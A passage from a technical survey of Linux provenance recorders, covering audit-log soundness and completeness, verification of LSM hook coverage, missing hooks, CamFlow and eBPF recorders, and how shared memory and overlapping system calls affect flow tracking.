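- complete if LS(t) ≤ L, meaning that it contains everything the specification calls for

Their main example comes from hospitals. A doctor who normally lacks permission to open a patient's file can "break the glass" in an emergency, on the understanding that the system will log what she does next. The specification is to record every read of a patient's file by a user who has previously broken the glass. Suppose a doctor does the following:

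```
time 1   reads Patel's file (one of her own patients)
time 2   breaks the glass
time 3   reads Novak's file
time 4   reads the canteen menu
```

The correct log contains one entry, for time 3. An empty log would be sound but incomplete, and a log with entries for times 1 and 3 would be complete but unsound, even though both reads happened. Soundness here is therefore stricter than Hi-Fi's requirement that a record be faithful to events. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues count surplus entries as errors because a log can grow so large that nobody reads it.

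They keep the specification separate from later queries on the log. When the doctor reads Novak's file, nobody knows whether its contents will leak. If they later leak, an investigator can query the log to find out who read the file. She gets the same answer from a sound and complete log as she would from an ideal one. In a provenance system, whether x reached y is also a query on the log, and D(R) is the set of pairs (x, y) for which the answer is yes.

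The theory requires that any information a specification places in the log be due there after a finite part of the run. "Log the read if the doctor never breaks the glass afterwards" would break this rule, because the system might have to wait forever to decide whether to log the read. Under this condition, Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues prove that keeping the log sound and complete at every step is a safety property, meaning that any run that violates it does so at some definite point. A mechanism that monitors a single run can therefore enforce it, which is not true of noninterference.

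The break-the-glass specification depends only on what happened in the run, while F also depends on what would have happened in other runs. A specification may use information from outside the run, so in principle someone could analyse a known program and specify all its flows, but a recorder has no such analysis of an unfamiliar program.

Specifications can deal with some kinds of absence. *Correct Audit Logging in Concurrent Systems with Negative Triggers* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021) extends them with conditions that certain events have not happened. For example, a hospital could log reads by users who had not first recorded a reason. But whoever writes the specification has to name the missing event in advance, and nobody investigating programs A and B would have known to watch for a file called flag.

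Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues also give an algorithm that inserts logging instructions into a program. They prove that the rewritten program behaves like the original and produces a sound and complete log, even if the original program's author tried to evade logging. The proof applies to a small formal language and a class of specifications based on function calls. It assumes that the compiler, the algorithm and the system that runs the program can be trusted, and it doesn't cover later tampering with the log. The team built a tool on the same model for OpenMRS, a medical records system written in Java.

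### LPM's definition

Bates and colleagues' definition of whole-system provenance is close to a logging specification, though they don't state one. It calls for a complete description of users and groups controlling processes that interact with "controlled data types". These are files, inodes, superblocks (which describe whole file systems), socket buffers, messages between processes, message queues, semaphores and shared memory. They call such a record "gapless" and base their claim to have achieved it on earlier verification of the LSM hooks.

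In the audit-logging theory's terms, LS(t) would be the set of all authorised interactions with those objects during the run, and "gapless" would mean LS(t) ≤ R. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't specify how much each entry must contain. A log that records only that a process read a file and one that also records the position and number of bytes could both be gapless, though they would support different inferences. Correctness also requires soundness, which a gapless log can lack. An entry for an operation that failed after LPM's hook had run leaves no gap, but it makes the log unsound.

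Completeness also depends on which objects a recorder tracks. Bates and colleagues looked at four earlier recorders, SPADE, the Lineage File System, PASS and Hi-Fi, and found that all of them tracked operations on controlled data types. They adopted their list of these types because it includes everything those systems tracked. LPM's definition is therefore at least as broad as its predecessors', but this doesn't show that the list covers every route information can take.

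Bates and colleagues also say that LPM must observe "all information flows that pass through controlled data types". If that includes implicit flows, a gapless record is not enough, as the missing file example shows. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that LPM can't observe timing or cache channels, and Pasquier and colleagues limit their CamFlow example of blocking leaks to explicit flows.

For explicit flows, a gapless record gives flow completeness if its entries are in the right order and every transfer between processes passes through a recorded operation. Data that travel from x to y then enter each process along the way through a recorded input and leave through a later recorded output. The black-box assumption links each input to the later output, so a reader can follow the whole path and (x, y) is in D(R). Transfers through shared memory don't pass through a recorded operation, and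 CamFlow fills in the missing link only by assuming a flow.

Pasquier and colleagues claim that CamFlow is accurate as well as complete. They analyse the kernel's source code to work out which pieces of graph each hook will produce, then check by hand that these are what they expect. This can catch a hook that records a write as a read. Accuracy in this sense differs from precision, since the check would miss the false pair (c, q) from the process with three inputs, because every entry behind that pair is correct.

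## How hook coverage has been verified and tested

LPM's record can be gapless only if its hooks cover every relevant operation. Bates and colleagues argue that they do in four steps:

1. The kernel calls an LSM authorization hook before every security-sensitive operation.
2. Every interaction with a controlled data type counts as security-sensitive.
3. LPM adds a provenance hook directly after each authorization hook.
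4. Every path to an operation on a controlled data type therefore passes a provenance hook, so LPM can record the operation.

The conclusion holds if the premises are true. Step 2 is a definition. Step 3 describes LPM's own patch, and a reviewer can verify it by checking the roughly 170 places where the patch adds a hook. Step 1 is a claim about the whole kernel, and Bates and colleagues did not test it. They write that earlier research had "formally verified" it and that LPM inherits this assurance. They acknowledge that they did no independent formal verification of LPM.

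The research they rely on began with two studies from 2002 by the same three people at IBM. One analysed the kernel's source code, and the other logged what a running kernel did.

### Searching the source code

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, examined Linux 2.4.9 with the 4 September 2001 version of LSM, which was then a separate patch. LSM's developers had placed the hooks by hand, and little work had gone into checking them.

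CQUAL is a tool that lets a programmer attach labels to the variables in a C program and reports where the labels conflict. Zhang and colleagues used the labels "checked" and "unchecked". A variable that refers to a file, or to any other object of a controlled data type, starts as unchecked. It becomes checked when the kernel calls an authorization hook on it. Any function that reads or writes a field of the object requires a checked variable. The call that moves a program's position in a file passes the test:

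```
file = fget(fd)         find the file: unchecked
security hook(file)     from here on: checked
llseek(file)            requires a checked file, so no error
```

Without the middle line, CQUAL would report an error, even if many function calls separated the place where the kernel finds an object from the place where it uses it. Unlike a test, the analysis doesn't require running the code.

The kernel has far too many such variables to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler to find them and wrote scripts to insert the labels. CQUAL gave a variable the same label throughout a function, so it could not represent a variable that became checked partway through. The scripts therefore created a new, checked variable after each hook and substituted it for the old one in the lines below. This is correct only if the function cannot skip the hook or jump back above it. The modified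 compiler tested each function for this, and the researchers handled the exceptions by hand.

If CQUAL found no errors, that would mean some hook had run on each object before the kernel used it, but not necessarily the right hook. CQUAL would accept a check for read permission even before a function that writes. Zhang and colleagues called the stronger property "complete authorization" and showed how to test it with more labels. Deleting a file, for example, requires three checks on its directory, for permission to search it, to write to it and to remove a file from it. To use these labels, they needed to know which checks each operation requires, which they learned from their study of the running kernel.

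The analysis covered the kernel's file system, memory management, networking and communication between processes. It left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of the controlled objects. It assumed that programs reach the kernel's other data only through the controlled data types, and treated bugs that bypass those types as a separate problem.

CQUAL could also miss errors in a known way. Kernel code often gets one object from another, such as a file's inode from a directory entry. When the code assigned such an inode to a checked variable, CQUAL treated the inode as checked too. Zhang and colleagues knew how to correct this but had not yet done so. Even if CQUAL had reported no errors, that would therefore not have proved that there were none.

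Bates and colleagues took their list of controlled data types from this study but left out processes, kernel modules, network devices and sockets. Because LPM has hooks for processes and sockets, the omission affects LPM's definition of completeness more than what it can capture.

### What the analysis found

CQUAL reported 524 paths on which an unchecked object could reach a function that required a checked one:

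| Part of the kernel | Paths with errors | After removing "safe" functions | Controlled variables involved at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 | 10% |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 | 9% |
| Networking | 431 | 73 | 22% |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| Total | 524 | 126 | |

Most of these paths were false alarms. A common one involved a function that lowers an inode's reference count, which needs no permission check. Zhang and colleagues identified such "safe" functions by hand and reran the analysis, which left 126 paths. They expected more false alarms among these, and they had not fully examined the paths that the kernel itself starts.

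At least one error was real. Suppose a program has opened myfile for writing and target_file only for reading, and asks the kernel to lock myfile:

1. The program identifies myfile by a number, called a file descriptor.
2. The kernel looks up the file behind the number and calls the authorization hook on it.
3. A second thread of the program makes the same number refer to target_file.
4. The function that sets the lock receives the number instead of the file, looks it up again and locks target_file.

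Zhang and colleagues showed how to exploit this. The login program tries to lock a file that every user can read, so a user who locked that file first could cause trouble. The researchers posted a fix, which later kernels included.

This kind of race makes system-call interception unreliable, and moving the check into the kernel had not removed it in this case. A provenance hook placed directly after the authorization hook would have recorded a lock on myfile.

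Other errors followed a similar pattern but had no obvious exploit. For instance, hooks often checked a directory entry, while the operation that followed acted on the inode. This works as long as the connection between the two doesn't change before the operation runs. Ordinary users can't easily change that connection, but both an access-control module and a recorder depend on it staying the same.

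Some operations had no check at all. When a program crashes, the kernel can save a copy of its memory to a "core" file. The kernel called a hook when it created the file but not when it wrote the contents, even though Pohly and colleagues had chosen LSM for Hi-Fi partly because the kernel's own actions also pass through hooks. Everything in a process's memory could therefore reach the disk with only the file's creation recorded. Someone reading the provenance record who knows what a core file is could still infer the flow, but someone looking only for writes would miss it.

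### Watching a running kernel

In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) used Linux 2.4.16 with the LSM patch of 10 December 2001. Their modified compiler inserted a call before each access to a field of a controlled object. The running kernel then logged these accesses, the hooks it had called and the system call each belonged to.

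Nobody had a list of the checks that each operation ought to have. Edwards and colleagues assumed that the LSM developers had placed most hooks correctly, so an operation whose checks differed from those of similar operations was probably a mistake. One of their rules compares two accesses, o1 and o2:

```
if     event(o1) = event(o2)  and  operation(o1) = operation(o2)
then   checks(o1) = checks(o2)
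```

An event is a system call with particular inputs. Under the rule, the permissions a program needs should not depend on which path the kernel takes through its code. Where checks may legitimately differ, the software sorted accesses with the same checks into the largest groups it could, and the researchers judged whether the groups made sense.

They found four anomalies:

- A program can change which groups its process belongs to. The current version of this system call had a hook, but an older version, kept for compatibility, did not. The standard C library no longer offered the old version, so the researchers wrote a test in assembly language to show that it still worked.
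- A program can choose which process the kernel notifies about activity on a file. The command for this had a hook, but two other operations changed the same setting without one.
- A program could also choose which signal the kernel sends for this purpose, again without a check.
- The kernel called a hook each time a program read a file with the read system call, but not when the program read the same file through memory.

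The LSM developers corrected all of them except the reads of memory-mapped files. They decided that nobody should map a file into memory if the file needs a check on every read.

LPM's record is supposed to show which users and groups control each process. On a kernel missing the hook for groups, a process could change its groups without LPM recording the change.

The method has two main weaknesses. The first is that it can find faults only in code that runs. The workload included LMBench, a set of speed tests that exercises about 20% of the kernel's code, along with a vulnerability scanner, a kernel compilation, some ordinary use and programs written to investigate suspected faults. To keep the log manageable, the researchers recorded only one system call in 20. They analysed the file system in detail but had only begun to analyse processes, so the networking code, where CQUAL had reported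 the most errors, remained largely unexamined. The second weakness is that if an operation is never checked, there may be no inconsistency for the software to detect, so a person has to notice the missing check.

Jaeger, Edwards and Zhang continued this line of work in *Consistency Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2004). Ganapathy and colleagues then addressed hook placement itself in *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2005).

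The two 2002 studies fell short of formal verification. CQUAL has a formal theory behind it, and Zhang and colleagues described their result as verifying complete mediation for key data structures, but they also reported real faults, unresolved warnings and a known blind spot. Edwards and colleagues were more cautious. They distinguished their approach, which looks for particular errors, from certification, which is meant to give assurance about a whole system. They considered it an open research question whether enough checks of this kind could provide comparable confidence.

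### Why access control needs fewer hooks

Even if the verification had been perfect and the kernel never used a controlled object without the correct permission check, a recorder built on the same hooks could still miss flows.

An access-control module checks whether a process may perform an operation, and once it has granted permission it may not need to check again. Zhang and colleagues' analysis treats an object that has passed a check as still checked when it moves from function to function, so one hook can cover any number of later transfers. But a provenance recorder has to capture each transfer that could carry new information.

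A program can send several messages to the same address in one request. If it is allowed to send the first, it is normally allowed to send the rest, so access control needs only one check. But if provenance is recorded only when that check runs, an investigator comparing the logs of the two machines may find several messages arriving and only one leaving.

Giving up access is another example. A process needs permission to attach a segment of shared memory, but there is rarely a reason to stop it from detaching one. A recorder that infers possible data flows for as long as the segment is attached must detect when it is detached, or it will keep inferring flows that are no longer possible.

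Edwards and colleagues found a third case but did not treat it as a fault. When a program reads a file, the kernel looks at the file's directory to see whether it should send a signal about the read. This access had no separate check, and they concluded that the permission to read the file should cover it. That is sensible for access control, but for provenance it misses a flow of information from the reader to another process, because the process that receives the signal learns that the read took place. An entry for the read does not identify that process.

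### Testing for information flow

Georget, Jaume and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux*, examined the LSM hooks for information flow control. They observed that earlier verification of LSM had dealt only with access control, and that nobody had asked whether the information flow control systems built on it were reliable.

The analysis starts from containers, the places that can hold information, such as files, pipes, network sockets, message queues and process memory. Data move when the kernel copies them from one container to another or gives a process access to them. A recorder can capture every such movement only if each kernel code path that causes one passes through a hook.

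To test this, Georget and colleagues used control-flow graphs obtained while compiling the kernel. Each node in such a graph is a piece of code, and the links show which pieces can run after which. A path through a system call that moves data without passing a hook is a gap in coverage. Georget and colleagues therefore looked for a hook on the path the data takes, whereas Zhang and colleagues had followed an object to see whether the kernel had checked it.

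On Linux 4.3, according to a later summary by Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, they found hooks missing in five places:

- operations on pipes
- splice, a system call that moves data to or from a pipe inside the kernel, so the program never has to read them into its own memory
- repeated messages on a socket
- removing a mapped region from a process's memory
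- detaching shared memory

Pasquier and colleagues conclude from this work that a few additional hooks are enough to intercept all information flows between kernel objects. *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory*, a separate paper by Georget and colleagues, addresses the flows that continue while memory is shared.

The result also weakens the argument for LPM. Bates and colleagues want LPM to observe all information flows through controlled data types, and they argue that it can because LSM mediates access to those types. The five gaps in Linux 4.3 show that this reasoning can fail. LPM ran on an older kernel, 2.6.32, so we can't tell from these gaps exactly what it missed, but verifying access control could not have ruled out such gaps. Like Hi-Fi, LPM added its own hook for received network messages, so its developers knew of at least one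 case in which the existing hooks were inadequate for recording provenance.

### CamFlow's patch

CamFlow's developers turned Georget and colleagues' suggestions into a kernel patch. They released it for Linux 4.14.10 on 1 January 2018 (CamFlow, 2018), and versions for Linux 4.14.13 and 4.14.14 followed on 10 and 17 January. By July, the developers described the version for Linux 4.17.11 as making the suggested changes "and more". They published another release in April 2021.

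CamFlow has a better case for complete hook coverage than Hi-Fi or LPM because its patch is based on an analysis of information flow. But that analysis was done on Linux 4.3. The descriptions of the five releases refer back to the 2017 paper and do not mention a new analysis of each patch's target kernel. If Linux 4.14 had added a new way to move data, porting the old hooks would not have revealed it.

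Pasquier and colleagues check accuracy by re-examining the source code to predict the piece of graph, or model, that each hook will produce. One example is the hook that runs after a program has changed an extended attribute, which is additional information stored with a file. Further analysis finds which hooks each system call can reach and produces a model of the whole call.

Pasquier and colleagues admit that checking the models by hand takes considerable knowledge of the Linux kernel, and they invite others to scrutinise the results. Their software regenerates the models during CamFlow's routine tests and publishes them with the code, so a change in the kernel or CamFlow can show up as a change in a model.

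This helps with coverage only indirectly. The software builds the model of a system call from the hooks it finds, so the model omits any flow that has no hook. For example, if a call copies data from one pipe to another but has a hook only for the pipe it reads, the model would show only the read. A reviewer who knows the call well would see that the write is missing, but the software would not report an error.

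The models also show what CamFlow should produce according to its source code, which may differ from what it produces on a real machine. For example, a fault in the order of events might appear only when several processors are busy at once. Pasquier and colleagues planned to combine their analysis with benchmarks like those of Chan and colleagues, which examine the provenance a running recorder generates.

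For the rest of CamFlow's security, Pasquier and colleagues refer readers to Bates and colleagues' analysis of LPM, which relies on the research on LSM. Three generations of recorders have thus relied on the same few studies of hook placement. Of the three, only CamFlow adds evidence about information flow.

### Recorders in 2026

Houssel and colleagues' August 2026 study compares the methods that recorders now use to observe the kernel. They favour LSM hooks but call the completeness of those hooks an "open question". The standard kernel now includes some of the hooks that Georget and colleagues found to be missing. CamFlow, which Houssel and colleagues class as no longer maintained, still needs a patched kernel to get the rest.

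Most new recorders use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will not corrupt memory. Since Linux 5.7, these programs have been able to attach to LSM hooks, so a recorder can use the hooks without modifying the kernel.

This doesn't add missing hooks. Other kinds of eBPF program can attach to almost any kernel function, which could fill some of the gaps. But kernel developers change internal functions more freely than LSM hooks, so a recorder that relies on those functions may stop working, or miss something, after an update.

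LSM hooks also make it easier to leave out refused operations, because a recorder can run last, as CamFlow does. eBPF programs that don't use LSM hooks have to attach twice, where an operation begins and where its result is known. Houssel and colleagues measured the overhead with a program that created 50,000 files. Recording at the LSM hook added 7.27% to the processor time. Two alternatives that observed the same point in the kernel added 10.01% and 12.99% when they also captured the decision.

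Five of the eight provenance systems in the study record only system calls. Linux 6.14 has 407 system calls, and 282 of them accept at least one address in the program's own memory. All 282 are open to a race in which the program changes an argument after the recorder has read it. In 96 of these calls, the address leads to a file name or a similar reference.

The systems also differ widely in what they observe. eAudit covers 81 system calls, while ConProv, which is designed for containers (isolated groups of programs that share a kernel), observes only nine points in the kernel. Houssel and colleagues found no system based on system calls whose developers had assessed whether the calls they selected were sufficient for a complete record. These systems therefore have no argument comparable to LPM's, which itself has weaknesses.

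Houssel and colleagues ran workloads in which they knew in advance how many times a particular event would occur, then counted the recorded entries. Hi-Fi's developers had not reported a test of this kind. In a workload that started 50,000 processes, both eAudit and CamFlow recorded every one. In the tests with files and network connections, CamFlow lost 95% to 96% of the expected entries, while eAudit lost none.

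An independent count is strong evidence, but only for the event being counted. The 50,000 entries show that CamFlow reliably records new processes, but not whether it would record data moved by splice. A low count is also ambiguous, because an entry may be missing either because no hook covered the event or because the recorder lost the entry afterwards. Houssel and colleagues treat the missing entries in their tests as losses.

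### From one kernel version to the next

Hook coverage has been checked on several versions of Linux, but the recorders that rely on those results usually run on other versions. LPM used results for Linux 2.4.9 and 2.4.16 to support its coverage on 2.6.32, and CamFlow used results for 4.3 to support its coverage on 4.14 and later. A proof for one version may not hold for the next, because new code can let data flow without passing a hook, and a change to old code can put a hook in the wrong place.

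LSM had about 170 hooks when Pohly and colleagues built Hi-Fi, and Houssel and colleagues count 265 in Linux 6.14. A recorder written for an older kernel and ported to a newer one could leave the added hooks unused.

Even a known hook can be hard to keep correct, as the setting that controls which process receives signals about a file shows. Edwards and colleagues had found two ways to change this setting without passing a hook. They judged these to be faults because the ordinary command for changing it did call one. A later correction to the Linux kernel's file system code (*fs*) concerned that ordinary command. The kernel had been calling the hook even when it then left the setting unchanged. It also called the hook without locking the setting, so two simultaneous requests could leave the security module and the kernel with different information. A recorder using this hook could have logged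 a change that never happened.

Repeating an analysis can take little effort. Zhang and colleagues tried their tools on Linux 2.4.18 and needed only a few small changes to the kernel's build instructions and two source files. On a 667 MHz computer, the builds took about 30 minutes, inserting the labels about one minute, and running CQUAL about ten. Edwards and colleagues also ported their software to 2.4.18 with little work, and suggested using its results to check later kernels for unintended changes. Bates and colleagues do not report running either set of tools on the kernel they used for LPM.

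The most laborious part is human judgement, such as deciding which of CQUAL's warnings are harmless or whether one of CamFlow's models is missing a link. Some of these decisions can carry over to a new kernel. Zhang and colleagues expected their list of "safe" functions to remain fairly stable, so that a reviewer would mainly have to confirm that those functions had not changed in a way that mattered. Entirely new code would still need new decisions. An administrator who wants evidence of coverage for an LSM-based recorder on Linux 6.14 would need a fresh analysis of information flow in that kernel, including any patches and modules it runs, and a check that the recorder uses every hook the analysis relies on.

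## Memory-mapped files and shared memory

Some transfers of data have no hook in any version of Linux, because the kernel takes no part in them. When a program reads a file in the ordinary way, it makes a system call each time and the kernel copies the data into the program's memory. But a program can also ask the kernel to make the whole file appear as part of its memory, which is known as mapping the file. Suppose the agent's script maps customers.csv instead of reading it:

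1. The script opens the file and makes the system call mmap. It passes the file descriptor, the access it wants (reading, writing or both) and whether the mapping should be shared or private.
2. The kernel calls the LSM hook for mappings, and a recorder can make an entry.
3. The kernel sets aside a range of addresses in the script's memory for the file.
4. When the script first touches a page in this range, usually 4,096 bytes, the processor finds nothing there and hands control to the kernel. The kernel connects the page to its own copy of that part of the file. No LSM hook runs.
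5. From then on, the script reads and writes the page with ordinary processor instructions, and the kernel does not see them.

The entry made at step 2 is therefore the only one, so its contents matter. Viro's *audit mmap*, a correction to Linux's built-in audit system, explained that ordinary system call auditing did not capture mmap's fifth argument, the file descriptor, so the log showed that a program had mapped something but not what. A recorder at the LSM hook receives the file itself. Aqua Security's *security mmap file*, which documents one event in a current monitoring tool, lists the file's path and inode number, the access requested and the flags that make a mapping shared or private.

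Whether a mapping is shared or private determines which way data can flow. According to the Linux man-pages, changes made through a shared mapping reach the file and are visible to other processes that map it. With a private mapping, the process gets its own copy of any page it changes, so its changes reach neither the file nor other processes. The manual does not specify whether a private mapping shows changes that others make to the file later, so anyone reading the provenance record should assume that it may.

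Processes can use the same mechanism to share memory that isn't backed by an ordinary file. Under the POSIX standard, they map the same object in a temporary file system. The older System V interface has its own system calls and LSM hook, and a process "attaches" a segment of memory instead of mapping a file. The kernel implements both as files in a temporary file system, so Pohly and colleagues treat them identically in Hi-Fi, which can identify them like any other file.

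A process can also have access to a segment that it never attached, because a child inherits all of its parent's attached segments. In the kernel source that Android publishes, the function that counts a segment's users runs once for each inherited segment when the child is created, but the hook for attaching does not run again. To learn that the child has access, an investigator must combine the entry for its creation with the parent's earlier entries.

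Threads of the same process share all of its memory without needing to map it, and Linux also lets separate processes share their entire memory. Georget and colleagues therefore treat the memory, rather than the process or thread, as what holds information.

### Mappings as periods of time

Hi-Fi logs a mapping when it happens, along with the access requested. Pohly and colleagues argue that mediation is still complete if one conservatively assumes that flows through mapped files occur "whenever possible". This assumption is not in the log, so whoever queries the log has to apply it. Consider two processes, P and Q, that both map a file M:

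```
1  [p]  map    M    read, write
2  [q]  map    M    read
3  [p]  read   a
4  [q]  write  x
```

Suppose P copies the contents of a into M just after time 3, and Q then copies them from M into x. An investigator traces x back to Q, from Q to M, and from M to P at time 1. If she treats the mapping as a single event, she looks only at what P had read before time 1, as she would for an ordinary write, so she finds nothing and misses a.

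The kernel had no further event to log. To find a, the investigator has to treat entry 1 as the start of a period in which anything P has read, or later reads, can enter M, and entry 2 as the start of a period in which anything in M can reach Q. The four entries give flow completeness under this rule of inference but not under the simpler one.

An analyst also needs to know when a process's access to a mapped file or shared memory segment ends. Hi-Fi's table of hooks includes one for mapping a file and one for attaching a segment, but none for unmapping, detaching or changing the access that a mapping allows.

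Without entries for unmapping, she must assume that P keeps M mapped until P ends or starts another program, since both discard the mapping. If P is a server that maps M for one second at startup and then runs for a year, every file it reads during that year counts as a possible source of M. The assumption adds false dependencies but does not hide any real flow.

A log can miss a possible data flow when a process changes its access to a mapped file. Process P may map file M as read-only and later ask the kernel to make the mapping writable. Hi-Fi's log would still show a read-only mapping, so an investigator who relied on it would conclude that nothing could flow from P to M. Linux allows this change on a shared mapping only if P opened M for writing. If the log records how P opened M, the investigator could therefore use that instead of the access shown in the mapping entry.

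Pohly and colleagues mention recording the access but not whether a mapping is shared or private. Nearly every Linux program maps the standard C library privately and then changes part of its own copy. An investigator who mistook these mappings for shared ones would have to assume that each program could write to the library and so pass information to all the others.

### CamFlow's edges

Pasquier and colleagues observed that earlier systems logged only the association between a process and its shared memory. Queries either ignored the memory or became much more complex. CamFlow moves the conservative assumption out of the query and into the recorder, which adds links (edges) to the graph. With arrows in the direction the data move, its rule is:

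```
when process p receives data from an object o:
    add  o → p
    for each shared state s that p holds:   add  p → s

when process p sends data to an object o:
    for each shared state s that p holds:   add  s → p
    add  p → o
```

A shared state here is a mapped file or a shared memory segment. Pasquier and colleagues explain that CamFlow finds a process's shared states by going through the kernel's description of the process's memory, so it doesn't depend on a log of mappings and unmappings. The 2018 version extends the idea to threads by treating a process's memory as a state they share.

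Suppose process P writes to a shared memory region M and process Q reads from it. CamFlow does not have to record the individual memory accesses, because P can put into M only what it has already received, and what Q reads from M can reach a file or socket only when Q writes or sends something. The provenance graph also needs a link between P and M at the time of mapping, in case P had already read data that it could then copy into M.

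Suppose that P reads a, b and c, and afterwards Q writes x and y, while both share M. Each read adds a path into M, such as a → P → M, and each write adds a path out of it, such as M → Q → x. A reader who joins them infers six derivations:

```
(a, x)  (b, x)  (c, x)
(a, y)  (b, y)  (c, y)
```

If P passed on only the contents of a and Q used them only in x, then (a, x) is the only real pair. The record misses nothing, but its precision, the share of inferred pairs that are real, is 1/6.

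The problem grows with the number of processes that share the memory. The PostgreSQL database, for example, serves each client with a separate process and keeps data in memory that all of them share. Suppose 20 such processes each read 10 files and then each write 10 others. If they shared nothing, a reader of the provenance record would infer 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 input-output pairs. With shared memory, any of the 200 inputs may have reached any of the 200 outputs, so the reader would infer 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs. If the processes in fact kept their work separate, sharing memory made the record 20 times less precise.

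Pasquier and colleagues identify shared memory as a major source of false positives. They suggest capturing flows inside applications, for instance by rewriting programs to report their own data flows, but note that analysis of such detailed records is relatively unexplored.

The rule can also miss a flow. Suppose P shares M with Q, and Q shares a second segment, N, with a third process, R. P reads a and puts it in M. Q copies it from M to N without making a system call, and R reads it from N and writes it to x. The rule, as Pasquier and colleagues state it, adds a → P → M when P reads and N → R → x when R writes, but it adds nothing between M and N because Q neither received nor sent anything through the kernel. An investigator could connect M to N only by working out that Q held both segments at the time.

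### When system calls overlap

In 2017, a year before Pasquier and colleagues' paper, Georget and colleagues described the problem of chains in their work on concurrent system calls and shared memory. They studied three information-flow trackers based on LSM hooks: KBlare, Laminar and Weir, which runs on Android. These trackers attach labels to files, processes and other containers and pass the labels on as data move, much as CamFlow does with its "confidential" label.

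KBlare kept a list of each process's shared segments and updated their labels, but it did not follow a chain from one segment through a process to another segment. Georget and colleagues had no complete implementation to test, so they wrote a small one from KBlare's published design. In that version, whether labels reached the final file depended on the order in which the processes set up their mappings.

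They also found a fault in how trackers handle ordinary reads and writes. An LSM hook runs before the data move, and the tracker copies the labels at that point. In between, the process may have to wait, and another process can change what it is about to read. With a pipe, this can happen as follows:

1. A receiver starts to read from an empty pipe. The hook runs, and the tracker copies the pipe's labels to the receiver. The pipe has no relevant label yet. The receiver waits for data.
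2. A sender that has read a labelled file writes the contents to the pipe. The tracker adds the label to the pipe.
3. The data reach the receiver, which writes them to a new file. The hook for the receiver's read has already run, so neither the receiver nor the new file gets the label.

KBlare and Weir both failed in this way. Georget and colleagues built two small apps on Weir, one to send a text and one to receive it. The label arrived with the text only if the user pressed "send" before "receive".

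Laminar avoids the fault by locking the entire system call, so that concurrent reads and writes can't interfere with each other. As a result, one read from a slow network drive might delay all the others. Laminar also requires programs to open pipes in non-blocking mode, but many existing programs rely on reads from an empty pipe waiting for data.

The same timing affects a provenance log. Hi-Fi records pipe reads at the hook that the three trackers use, so in this case its log would list the receiver's read before the sender's write. An investigator who relied on this order would rule out a flow that took place. The hook that Pohly and colleagues added for received messages corrects the order for sockets but not for pipes.

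### An algorithm with a proof

In Georget and colleagues' solution, every flow opens at a hook before any data can move and closes after the last moment when data can move. In between, data may move once, many times or not at all, but the tracker detects only the opening and closing. The flow for a read stays open for the length of the system call, and the flow for a mapping stays open as long as the mapping exists.

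Let Eₖ be the set of pairs (y, z) for which a flow from y to z is open after event k. Let Eₖ* be the set of pairs connected by a chain of such flows, counting each container as connected to itself. The algorithm builds up a set S of inferred flows:

```
S₁   = E₁*
Sₖ₊₁ = { (x, z) : for some y,  (x, y) ∈ Sₖ  and  (y, z) ∈ Eₖ₊₁* }
```

In other words, whatever may already have reached y can now spread along any chain of open flows that starts at y. In the example with three processes, it works like this:

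| Event | Containers that may hold data from a |
|---|---|
| P and Q share M; Q and R share N | a |
| P starts to read a | a, P, M, Q, N, R |
| P finishes reading | a, P, M, Q, N, R |
| R starts to write x | a, P, M, Q, N, R, x |

The algorithm finds the flow from a to x even though Q makes no system call. It also respects order, so if R had finished writing x before P started to read a, the flow from R to x would already have been closed and the algorithm would not have inferred (a, x). With the pipe, the receiver's read is still open when the sender writes, so the label passes straight through to the receiver.

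The team used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove two results about the algorithm. First, it misses no flow that could have occurred, given the openings and closings the tracker observed. Second, every pair it infers would be a real flow in at least one sequence of data movements that fits those events. Therefore, no other method that uses only the same events can infer fewer pairs without risking a missed flow.

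The second result limits what better algorithms can achieve. In the example with P and Q, this algorithm infers the same six pairs as CamFlow's rule. It must include all six because any of them could have been real. The five false ones could be removed only with more information about what the processes did with their memory.

The proofs concern a model in which information moves when a process copies it from one container to another. They don't cover implicit flows, and they assume that every flow opens at an event the tracker can detect. Georget and colleagues rely on their separate analysis of hook coverage to support this assumption. The proofs also don't show that the kernel code implements the algorithm correctly.

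The implementation, Rfblare, runs on Linux 4.7 and adds a hook just before a system call returns to mark the end of most short flows. Mappings don't need a hook to mark their end, because the kernel already tracks which files each process has mapped, and Rfblare looks this up. Rfblare uses a hook for changes of access, since a read-only mapping may become writable. When a debugger attaches to another process, Rfblare treats the two as connected in both directions until the debugger detaches.

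Rfblare labelled the files correctly in both the pipe and the shared-memory tests. To measure its overhead, the team compiled the Linux kernel 30 times in each configuration, with labels on up to 2,000 source files. Time spent in the kernel rose from 83.0 seconds to 84.6 with no labels and to 86.9 with 2,000, an increase of 2% to 5%. The total time stayed at about 171 seconds. Compilation uses many files and short-lived processes but little shared memory, so these figures may not hold for a database whose processes all share one large segment.

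A provenance recorder could use the algorithm without keeping labels. If its log recorded when every flow opened and closed, an investigator could run the algorithm on the log afterwards. Hi-Fi's log records most of the openings but few of the closings.

### Observing the memory itself

A tool can detect when a program uses shared memory by withdrawing the program's permission for a page. The program's next access to that page then makes the processor hand control to the kernel, as it already does when a program uses a page for the first time. The tool can repeat this at any time.

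Thalheim, Bhatotia and Fetzer (2016), in *INSPECTOR*, use this for programs with several threads. INSPECTOR is a library that takes the place of the standard thread library, so the program itself needs no changes. It divides each thread's work into stretches that begin and end where the thread synchronises with others, for instance by taking or releasing a lock. It then records which pages the thread uses in each stretch:

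1. At the start of a stretch, INSPECTOR withdraws permission for all the memory it tracks.
2. The first time the thread reads or writes a page, the processor stops it. INSPECTOR notes the page and the type of access, restores permission and lets the thread continue.
3. At the end of the stretch, INSPECTOR compares the pages the thread has changed with the shared originals, byte by byte, and copies the changes across.
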